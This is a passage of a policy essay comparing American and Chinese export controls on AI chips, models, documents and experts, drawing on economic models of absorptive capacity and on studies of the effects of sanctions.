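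AI's effect on research may be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses an assessment by the independent evaluator METR. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

Chinese laboratories can use AI agents too, including their own, but for now the agents are most useful to people who are already skilled researchers. Someone has to notice when an apparent improvement is only noise, and Epoch's researchers had to check every result. The agents also need a lot of computing power. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If agents take over more of the research, a shortage of chips will increasingly mean a shortage of agents to do it.

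### Chips or know-how

Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. DW reports that the model rivals Claude Fable 5 on key tests. The White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive disputed that account (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

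Fable's answers can't explain most of K3's ability. Because of the Commerce Department's order in June, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 19 days before K3 came out. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, that was enough time to refine a nearly finished model but not to build one. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos model. Answers from older Claude models may have contributed more because, if Anthropic is right, Moonshot had been collecting them for longer.

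The evidence that Moonshot depends on American chips is stronger. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China, although Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, useful for experiments but too few to train a model like K3. Moonshot dropped a much larger deal, a $150 million agreement to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, after BIS issued its remote-access rule in November, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If Moonshot lost such access entirely, it would still have the people who made K3 and their skills, but *The Business Times* reported, from unnamed sources, that the company expects the time between its major releases would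 double to a year or more.

DeepSeek gave a similar explanation in its December 2025 report on V3.2, which says the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less computing. Although a laboratory might prefer to blame its chips rather than its staff, the explanation fits how such models usually behave, and readers can compare the amounts of computing.

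Estimates of the remaining gap between American and Chinese models are rough. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable estimate of the gap between publicly available models in one important field. The gap may differ in other fields, and the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models. Distillation may also raise Chinese models' scores on standard tests more than it improves their general ability, because copied answers tend to help most with the kinds of question a laboratory chose to copy.

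Even if the true gap is a year, it is smaller than you would expect from the difference in computing power. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that additions to the world's capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold difference amounts to about two years of growth. Some of the discrepancy arises because Chinese companies rent chips abroad and American companies use many of theirs to serve customers, but published methods, distillation and skilled engineering must also account for a good part of it.

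Having more chips does not guarantee a better model. Meta had far more of them than DeepSeek in 2025, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers that April. Meta then offered enormous pay packages to researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, which suggests that it valued their experience highly.

Until about 2024, when the best Chinese laboratories were still learning from designs like Llama, a lack of know-how probably limited them more than a lack of computing power. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, computing power now seems to be the greater limit. A less experienced Chinese company would probably waste many of the chips that Moonshot has just lost. But Moonshot's researchers also need chips to keep learning, because they find out which ideas work at scale mainly by training larger models.

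## China's limits on technology and experts leaving the country

China also restricts what its own companies and experts may take abroad. As Chinese firms have moved ahead in batteries, solar panels and some kinds of AI, Beijing has more know-how to protect. It has the same problems as Washington in controlling published research, online services and people who already have the skill.

### The catalogue

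China's main export-control list for technology, as opposed to goods, is its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The catalogue, published by the ministries of commerce and of science and technology, separates prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, from restricted ones, which exporters need a licence for.

CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), has 23 entries for prohibited technologies. They include the processing of rare earths, the design of jet engine cores, the making of Xuan calligraphy paper and the acupuncture points used for anaesthesia in cranial surgery. Most of the entries are recipes and methods, and separate lists cover goods with military uses. In July 2025, Chinese ministries added technology for battery cathodes and lithium extraction. CSET interprets this as a sign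 that China is confident of its lead in both.

The first AI entries date from 2020. That August, President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, which was under pressure to sell TikTok's American business. Three weeks later China restricted the export of "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis", according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. That phrase describes TikTok's recommendation algorithm fairly well. Beijing could now let ByteDance sell the app but stop it from handing over the software that chooses the videos.

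### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, according to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

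The announcement is a draft, and the public could comment on it until 15 November. The new bans and licence requirements will not start until the ministries bring a revised catalogue into force, and the announcement sets no date for that. Only a duty to register exports took effect at once.

The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, but only restrict technology that uses AI to find software flaws, a tool that defenders also need. It would also ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" (the most sensitive legal category of data) and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

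The table gives the main tests for restricted AI technology, as reported by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article.

| Technology | What brings it under the restrictions |
| --- | --- |
| Large models | Any one of: training on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data; at least 10²⁶ calculations in training; at least 2 trillion parameters; a place in the world's top ten for ability |
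| Agents | Any one of: planning tasks of 20 or more steps; coordinating 60 or more agents; using 200 or more outside tools, each with minimum success rates. A separate test covers fast decision-making in changing situations |
| Chip design | Advanced features, such as manufacture at 14 nanometres or below, or advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters | Technology for linking and running 10,000 or more AI chips |

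The draft's computing threshold for models is the one BIS used in its January 2025 control on weights, but the parameter count may matter more for Chinese models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. If a model with 2 trillion parameters uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is 6 per cent of the computing threshold, but the draft would still cover the model because of its total parameter count.

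According to 荣, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ranking test is awkward because a competitor's release of a better model could change whether a company's model meets it, and because different rankings disagree.

The threshold for agents is probably low. The planning test requires a 90 per cent success rate on subtasks, and an agent with that rate at each step would finish only about 12 per cent of 20-step tasks (0.9²⁰) if any failed step fails the task. 荣 thinks the rules could cover the work agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies transfer the technology abroad or install it there.

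China's chip rules are almost the reverse of the American ones. Under the catalogue, Huawei could sell finished Ascend chips abroad without a licence but would need one to transfer the design. 荣 explains this as a way to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese designs through joint ventures. The cluster rules cover the software that keeps a training run going when chips fail, so they partly control codified process knowledge.

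The solar rules go furthest towards controlling know-how in all its forms. They cover documents and any key equipment that carries technology meeting the thresholds. The ministry's reason is that solar technology often leaves the country when a Chinese company exports a production line, installs it, adjusts it and later upgrades it. A company doing any of this with listed technology would need a licence. The Bucy panel ranked ready-to-run factories first among ways of passing on technology, and the Chinese ministries seem to hold much the same view. Solar panels themselves would stay free to export.

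### How an AI model could leave China

For AI models, the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves abroad from China. If a company in Brazil sends questions to a model that Alibaba runs, the technology stays with Alibaba and the draft doesn't apply. Nor does it apply to apps, websites, online software or small versions of models that run on a customer's own device. Installing a restricted model on the Brazilian company's servers is an export and needs a licence. A Chinese company that puts the model on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence, because it would keep control of the model.

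This line is clearer than the one the US Commerce Department drew in June 2026, when it treated access to two Anthropic models as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Chinese officials had considered going further, and by July had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. They may have held back because Chinese companies are winning foreign customers with cheap models, and would lose them if each customer needed a licence.

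The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion covers the downloadable versions of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not ERNIE 5.0, whose weights are secret. The ministry lists open-sourcing a restricted technology that a company has not yet released among the exports that would get automatic licences. It says these licences would mostly let companies export as soon as they file.

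An American laboratory can publish its weights without asking BIS. Even with an automatic licence, a Chinese laboratory would apparently have to tell the ministry first, which gives officials a chance to object before anyone downloads the weights. Chinese companies already seem to be doing something like this. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company had confirmed this when Stan wrote.

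### Registration and the Manus order

Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports they had started but not finished. They must register if they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. When registering, they give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The ministry leaves exporters to decide whether their technology is on the list. The registration requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

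The condition about foreign control fits the case of Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent that became widely known in spring 2025. That summer its developer moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to 荣, several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. Manus said in August that it was independent again.

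A licence rule for files would not have stopped this sale, because the know-how had left with the staff months earlier. The Chinese government instead blocked the purchase of the company that employed them. That keeps Meta from acquiring the team and its code, but it doesn't erase what Meta's engineers learned while the two companies worked together or bring the staff back from Singapore. The order's larger effect is probably on other founders, who now know that moving their headquarters may not free them to sell. New rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, let the government look at such moves earlier.

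### Limits on people

China's controls on individual AI experts are mostly informal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that these experts might reveal confidential information, or that the US government might detain them as a bargaining chip. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The Information reported that March that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent, High-Flyer, was holding their passports.

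No published rule sets out these limits, so it is hard to say how many people they affect. They should work better than Britain's old ban on emigrating mechanics, because an employer can hold an engineer's passport, whereas Britain relied on customs officers to recognise mechanics at the port. But researchers who can't travel learn less from foreign colleagues. The limits may also discourage Chinese researchers already abroad from coming home.

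China has also discouraged the export of manufacturing know-how. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Chinese officials had verbally encouraged local governments and regulators to curb technology transfers and equipment exports to India and South-East Asia. In July it reported that Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, had told most of the Chinese staff at its iPhone plants in India to go home, and that more than 300 had left. Foxconn gave no public reason, but it is reasonable to infer a link to government policy.

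The Foxconn withdrawal resembles the Soviet recall of experts from Chinese steel plants, but it probably did less damage. Foxconn kept Taiwanese staff in India who could continue the training, and Indian workers had been assembling iPhones for years. The steel plants had nobody to replace their Soviet experts.

China adopted a more formal rule on know-how in people's heads in October 2025, when 商务部 (2025) announced controls on technology for mining, refining and using rare earths to make magnets. The controls cover drawings, process settings and the technology for assembling, adjusting, maintaining and repairing production lines. Chinese citizens count as exporters wherever they are. They would need a licence even for an uncontrolled service if they knew it would substantially help rare-earth production abroad, a restriction similar to the US persons rule for chips. After trade talks with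 Washington, China suspended the controls until 10 November 2026, according to CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides*.

### Beijing's reasons and other readings

The commerce ministry calls the October draft a routine update of a list it has revised since 2001, and says the draft targets no country. It says its main concern is the misuse of AI, because tools that write malware could reach criminals or be used to attack critical infrastructure. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who add that the country once depended on imported technology and now has core technologies of its own to protect.

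Safety is a good explanation for the malware entry but a poor one for the solar entries, although the ministry points to military and space uses of solar cells. The list includes a production line that makes 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year, which surely matters mainly for commercial reasons.

Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, in a study for the Dutch government, conclude that China built its export control system mainly to deter and coerce in economic warfare, with industrial policy as a secondary aim. A newsletter reposted by Personal Learnings instead regards the catalogue as ordinary industrial policy. Both may be right, but about different lists. China can pressure foreign factories within weeks by withholding rare earths, because few others supply them, but it has much less power to coerce anyone by withholding AI methods while American laboratories are ahead.

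Some Chinese scholars want a wider system. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) describes a study in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that covers 63 technology sectors. The study calls the present management of the catalogue "weak", according to the newsletter, and takes the American system as its model. AI companies have reportedly opposed tighter controls. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says industry participants warned regulators that such controls could slow innovation and limit foreign use of Chinese models. The exemptions for online access and open source suggest that regulators took these warnings into account.

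### Chinese and American rules compared

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Licences for advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines | The catalogue leaves most products free; the draft adds key solar equipment |
| Documents | Licences for some secret technology; anyone may publish without BIS's permission | Bans or licences for listed technology; the draft exempts what is already public and offers automatic licences for new open-source releases |
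| People | Deemed export rule and US persons rule | Reported travel limits on AI staff; a rule on help with rare-earth production, suspended for a year |
| Online access | No general licence requirement for using models; a licence rule for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Outside the draft |

Chinese and American controls differ in large part because each country has different things that the other wants. Companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips and chipmaking machines, so Washington can achieve a lot by controlling physical goods. China's advantage in solar power and rare earths lies more in knowing how to run production lines well, and foreign buyers learn little about this from the finished product. China's controls therefore focus on designs, whole factories and the engineers who set them up.

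## When restricting written technology slows a rival

Wang's view that process knowledge matters most suggests an argument against controlling documents at all. Withholding documents achieves little, because a rival without process knowledge can't do much with them and a rival that has it can write its own. Wang did not draw this conclusion about export controls, but it follows fairly directly from the premises of the 2018 essay.

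Earlier cases support the argument that restricting written technology does little to slow a rival that lacks the skill to use it or one that can soon work it out alone. Chinese steel plants with Soviet blueprints but no training made no lasting gain, and British and French laboratories built advanced gas lasers within about six months of the Canadians. But the argument leaves out a rival that is skilled enough to use an idea but not yet able to discover it. CXMT may have been in this position in 2016, since its recruits from Samsung could follow brief notes on the recipe but perhaps could not have reconstructed it from memory.

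### Using an idea and finding it

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, explain why outside knowledge helps some firms more than others. They start from research on how people learn, including an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they understood the underlying concepts. Cohen and Levinthal argue that firms also need related knowledge before they can learn from others, and that they gain much of it through their own research and production.

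In simplified form, their model is N = R + a(R) × S, where N is the new knowledge a firm gains, R is what it discovers through its own research, and S is the outside knowledge available to it. The share it can absorb, a, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with R. If a is zero, outside knowledge is useless to the firm, as sceptics claim it is to weak rivals. The model doesn't support the sceptics' claim about strong rivals, because a firm that does more research gets more out of the same outside knowledge and so has more to lose if someone withholds it. That claim needs the further assumption that a strong rival would soon have found the same things itself.

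Cohen and Levinthal also suggest that some companies do basic research so that they can be a "fast second", able to quickly use a major advance made by a competitor. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project similarly describes DeepSeek's R1 model as impressive engineering by a fast follower.

The same article gives sceptics some support, because Cohen and Levinthal think that absorbing existing knowledge and creating new knowledge depend on very similar skills. If the two abilities grow together, a rival might pass through the middle stage quickly. But creating knowledge can still require more of those skills than absorbing it. For example, most people who can follow a mathematical proof could not have found it.

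Their statistical evidence is indirect. They used data on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers from 1975 to 1977 and assumed that firms find basic science harder to absorb than applied science. Firms spent more on research in industries where basic science was more relevant, but the relevance of applied science had no such effect overall. This is consistent with firms funding research partly to understand other people's research, but it doesn't measure how much any firm absorbed.

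### Three rivals lose half their documents

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes if one can replace the other. According to the sceptical argument, documents and process knowledge are complements for weak rivals and substitutes for strong ones. Both can be true, and a simple model helps to work out what happens for rivals in between.

Suppose that making the best product takes 100 methods. A rival has I of them in writing, its staff have enough process knowledge to use K of them, and they could have worked out D of them without any documents. T stands for its tools. Its output is:

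Y = T × min(K, max(I, D))

Suppose a rival gets its methods from documents or from its own research, whichever supplies more, so that documents and research are substitutes. It can use a method only if its staff have the skill, so methods and skill are complements. Its tools multiply what it achieves with the methods it can use. Suppose also that D = K²/100, where K is the percentage of all methods that its staff have the skill to use and D is the percentage that its own research could find. A rival with the skill to use half of all methods could then have found only a quarter of them itself.

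The numbers in the table are invented. All three rivals have the same tools (T = 1) and start with all 100 methods in writing. A control then cuts the number of methods they have in writing to 50.

| Rival | Methods it can use (K) | Methods it could find alone (D) | Output before | Output after | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | None |
| Middling | 70 | 49 | 70 | 50 | 29 per cent |
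| Strong | 95 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 5 per cent |

The weak rival still has more documents than it can use, and the strong one can replace nearly everything it lost. The mid-level rival could have used 20 of the missing methods but can't find them.

The amount withheld also matters. If the control took away all 100 documents, the weak rival's output would fall from 30 to 9, a loss of 70 per cent, while the middling rival would lose only 30 per cent. A rival with no documents resembles Japan before it had a technical library, but Chinese engineers already have one. Halving T would halve the output of all three rivals, unless they could make their own tools.

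These results assume that research can fully replace documents. Many economic models use a smoother formula, such as Y = T^a × I^b × K^c, in which more of one input only partly makes up for less of another. If b, the exponent on documents, is 0.3, halving the documents cuts every rival's output by 19 per cent, and the strongest rival loses the most in absolute terms.

The First World War provides some evidence for the smoother version. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied what happened when the war, and a later boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies, cut researchers off from each other's work. They compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from home. They found that productivity fell twice as much among those who relied on the top 1 per cent of research as among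 those who relied on the top 3 per cent. In absolute terms, productivity fell most among the most prolific scientists.

Prolific scientists had more output to lose, so this doesn't show that they lost the largest share of it. But even very able researchers evidently could not replace everything they had been getting from abroad. A country or company is probably strong in some methods and middling in others, which makes the middle case more common than the table suggests. This mix also makes a precise control difficult, because officials would have to know which methods a rival could use but would not soon discover on its own.

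China has become stronger in published science. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier papers from around the world. Between 2000 and 2025, the American share of the matches fell from 32 to 17 per cent and the Chinese share rose from 1 to 26 per cent. By 2025, Chinese papers also led in semiconductors and AI, while American papers kept a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

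Many of those Chinese papers could just repeat American ideas, so Chen and Esposito also traced where each phrase first appeared. The United States was the source of 41 per cent of phrases more than ten years old but only 12 per cent of newer ones, while China's share rose from 3 per cent to 46 per cent. A shared phrase doesn't prove that an inventor read a particular paper, and a new phrase can describe a small advance. Still, a change this large weakens the case for trying to keep American science from Chinese inventors. The change is much less relevant to a secret chip recipe or training method, which may never appear in a paper.

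### How long the delay lasts

A rival that loses a document can still look for the method, so the losses in the table are temporary. The delay is roughly the time the rival needs to rediscover the method, minus the time it would have needed to get the written version working. If those times are 12 and three months (invented numbers again), the control delays the rival by nine months. The delay ends earlier if someone leaks or publishes the method, or if the rival finds another that works equally well.

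AI can shorten the search by writing code, analysing results and suggesting what to try next. If half of the 12 months goes on this work and half on running experiments, and AI makes only the first half five times as fast, rediscovery takes about seven months. Further gains then depend mainly on faster experiments. An AI laboratory can speed these up by using more chips, so controls on chips also help to protect secret methods. A chip factory still has to wait weeks for each batch of wafers, so its secrets probably last longer than an AI laboratory's.

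So far, AI seems better at this supporting work than at finding the idea. In Epoch AI's test, two models failed to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. A rival that has heard what the secret method achieves has an easier task than those models had.

When research speeds up, a shorter delay can set a rival back just as far. If AI doubles the speed of research in both countries, the rival loses as much progress in a six-month delay as it used to lose in 12 months. If only the leading country speeds up, each month of delay leaves the rival further behind than it used to. The length of a delay in months is therefore a poor measure of a control's value in an accelerating field, although it matters for tasks that take a fixed time, such as replacing old encryption.

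### Whether a short delay compounds

Some supporters of controls argue that even a few months could be decisive, because better AI helps its owners build even better AI. Whether the lead grows depends on the kind of growth. Exponential growth keeps the lead constant in proportion. For example, if a laboratory's capability doubles every six months and its rival is three months behind on the same path, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable (2^(3/6)).

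A lead widens if growth gets faster as capability increases. A simple example is A = C/s, where A is capability, C is a constant and s is the number of months left before the formula reaches infinity. A leader with s months left is (s + 3)/s times as capable as a rival three months behind. That is 1.25 times with 12 months left and four times with one month left. No real technology reaches infinity, and shortages of chips, electricity or useful experiments would slow the growth at some point. But if AI research went through even a brief period like this, a secret method that put the leader three months ahead could give it a large advantage.

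Cohen and Levinthal describe another way an early disadvantage can last. Learning in one period makes learning easier in the next, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later be unable to recognise a valuable idea, let alone use it. They call this "lockout". Withholding documents from Chinese AI laboratories is unlikely to cause it, because they are investing heavily and have strong reasons to keep up. A severe chip shortage could make it more likely by depriving their researchers of practice.

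Absorptive capacity can also help the follower. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel apply Cohen and Levinthal's idea to whether countries converge or diverge. If some of the leader's discoveries get out, a follower with good researchers has more to learn as the leader speeds up. Chinese laboratories already learn from American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The compounding argument therefore works best if the leader can also keep its later discoveries secret, which is hard for several competing companies that sell access to their models.

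### Whether controls make a rival more skilled

Wang thinks American controls have had the opposite of their intended effect. According to a review in Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, Wang's *Breakneck* criticises the belief that Washington could strangle China with these controls, because they pushed Chinese companies to "break free of American restrictions". In the model above, a control on T or I could therefore raise K, which no export rule can take back.

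Customers are one reason this could happen. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* explains that Beijing had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch, because they risked losing access to foreign chips, and a Chinese supplier gets more practice as it gains customers.

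The most detailed evidence comes from an older control. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of 59 categories of goods that could have a military use. It had initially listed 77 categories but removed 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the 18 removed from the list, from 2000 to 2013. The table gives the estimated effects on the firms that lost access.

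| Outcome | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Value of controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5 per cent |
| Value of controlled goods imported from anywhere | −55.4 per cent |
| Research spending | +49.1 per cent |
| All patent applications | +41.3 per cent |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1 per cent |
| Active inventors | +30.4 per cent |

The firms could not fully replace American goods with imports from other countries, and they started doing more research. Their Chinese suppliers also filed 361 per cent more patent applications related to the controlled goods, though they had filed very few before. The increase was about one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers.

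This is good evidence that the firms tried harder. Liu and colleagues also found a similar rise in patents that were later granted, so the firms were probably not just copying foreign inventions. But the rise in research spending was not statistically significant when the researchers matched each firm with a very similar one. The supplier results are weaker still. The records of who supplied whom began in 2014, so some firms may have won these customers after 2007 because they had become more inventive.

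Liu and colleagues did not establish that the extra research made firms more productive. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent, and a company that reinvents a part it used to buy may file several patents without ending up with a better part. Blanding and Wen (2026), in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, warn that export controls may backfire. Liu and colleagues, who include Wen, are more cautious and leave open whether the benefits of the controls outweigh this drawback.

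Research on the Entity List has found worse outcomes for the companies on it. In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) compared Chinese firms on the list with similar firms not on it, and found that being listed reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or 14.0 per cent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. The most innovative firms in each industry had smaller declines, as the middle-case argument would predict.

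Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing cut firms' revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, but generally did not put them out of business. They could not tell whether the firms had moved work to new companies under other names, so some of the measured decline may be work that moved rather than stopped. They also cite several studies that found more innovation after listing, which contradicts Cao and colleagues.

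Two effects may explain much of this: a firm that loses a supplier has a reason to do research, but losing experienced colleagues makes research harder. The 2007 rule mostly took away goods, though listed firms also worked less with American inventors. That explanation would fit the evidence that people learn most from continuing contact, but the studies also differ in their methods, periods and kinds of firm.

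None of these studies isolates the effect of controls on written instructions, which probably spur a rival much less than controls on goods. A blocked import leaves customers looking for another supplier. But if an American company never meant to share its recipe, requiring a licence to share it leaves nobody in China worse off. Withholding knowledge could even discourage research, because firms gain less from learning how to absorb it. Cohen and Levinthal found that American firms in chemicals and in electrical equipment, a category that includes chips, spent more on research where competitors' knowledge leaked more easily, though the result was weaker under one of their statistical methods.

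### Whether selling keeps China dependent

Nvidia and others conclude from the spur argument that the United States should sell to China to keep it dependent. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* points out that Chinese developers used to build their software around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Developers who have spent years writing for CUDA have a reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips, because their process knowledge loses some of its value on another company's. Arm's chief executive, René Haas, quoted by Liu and colleagues, has likewise warned that controls force "other ecosystems to grow up". Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* discusses a compromise in which the performance limit would rise over time, so that American firms could stay in the Chinese market without selling their best chips.

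Selling chips to China can make it dependent on them only if it buys them, and Beijing no longer seems willing to. According to the newsletter AI Central, Chinese officials told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Dependence is also hard to use as leverage, because threatening to cut off the chips gives Chinese buyers more reason to find another supplier, while promising never to do so gives up the leverage. In Rhodium's scenarios for 2030, the American lead is no larger with more chip sales than with strict enforcement, even if the sales slow Chinese production as much as their supporters hope.

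Written technology creates even less dependence. DeepSeek started from the published design of Meta's Llama and had largely its own design within a year. A team that understands a document well enough to use it can usually change it too, whereas a team can use a chip without knowing how to make a better one.

### What secrecy costs the country that imposes it

Export controls stop applying to a document once it is published, so a company that wants to keep a method from China generally has to keep it from the American public as well. Many American universities and smaller laboratories, like the middling rival, are skilled enough to use the method but unable to find it soon. If keeping a method secret delays one Chinese laboratory and five American ones by nine months each, it may protect the company's lead and still slow American research as a whole. The company can reduce the American delay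 by sharing the method privately with American partners, but it has little reason to share with competitors.

Secrecy also hinders work inside the company. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm's absorptive capacity depends on links between people, including their knowledge of who could help with a problem or use new information. A laboratory that limits a method to a few employees loses the help of colleagues who might have improved it or noticed a use for it elsewhere. Protecting a method that someone could steal in a single file may well justify that loss. Secrecy is harder to justify for the thousands of minor details that a rival could find quickly.

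Controls can also reduce what the United States learns from China. Cao and colleagues found that American firms with Chinese collaborators filed fewer patents after sanctions hit their field. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that American technology restrictions reduced American patent applications in China by 12 to 90 per cent in the affected fields, and Chinese applications in the United States by 9 to 40 per cent. Patent offices publish applications, so fewer filings can mean less written technology for the other country's engineers to read, although many of the inventions will still appear in patents filed at home. This loss grows as China produces more of the new ideas. Chen and Esposito add that separating the two countries' research makes it harder for each to see what the other is building.

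Lost sales come mainly from controls on tools, but they also affect the research that produces new methods. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that if Chinese competitors take American chip companies' customers, those companies will have less revenue to spend on the next generation. Controls can also hurt sales they don't cover. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that after Washington restricted sales to Russia in 2014, American exporters also lost sales of other products and sales to other destinations, and their payrolls fell.

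The United States could also widen its lead by speeding up its own research. Branstetter (2024), in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World*, accepts the chip controls but expects them to have only a limited, short-run effect on the technology gap. Branstetter thinks a shortage of engineers is the biggest obstacle for America's leading chip and computing companies, and proposes issuing up to 500,000 skilled-worker visas a year for at least five years. The new engineers would add to American process knowledge no matter how quickly a rival rediscovered existing methods. But they would need to read their employers' methods to be much use, so the policy would work badly alongside secrecy rules based on nationality.
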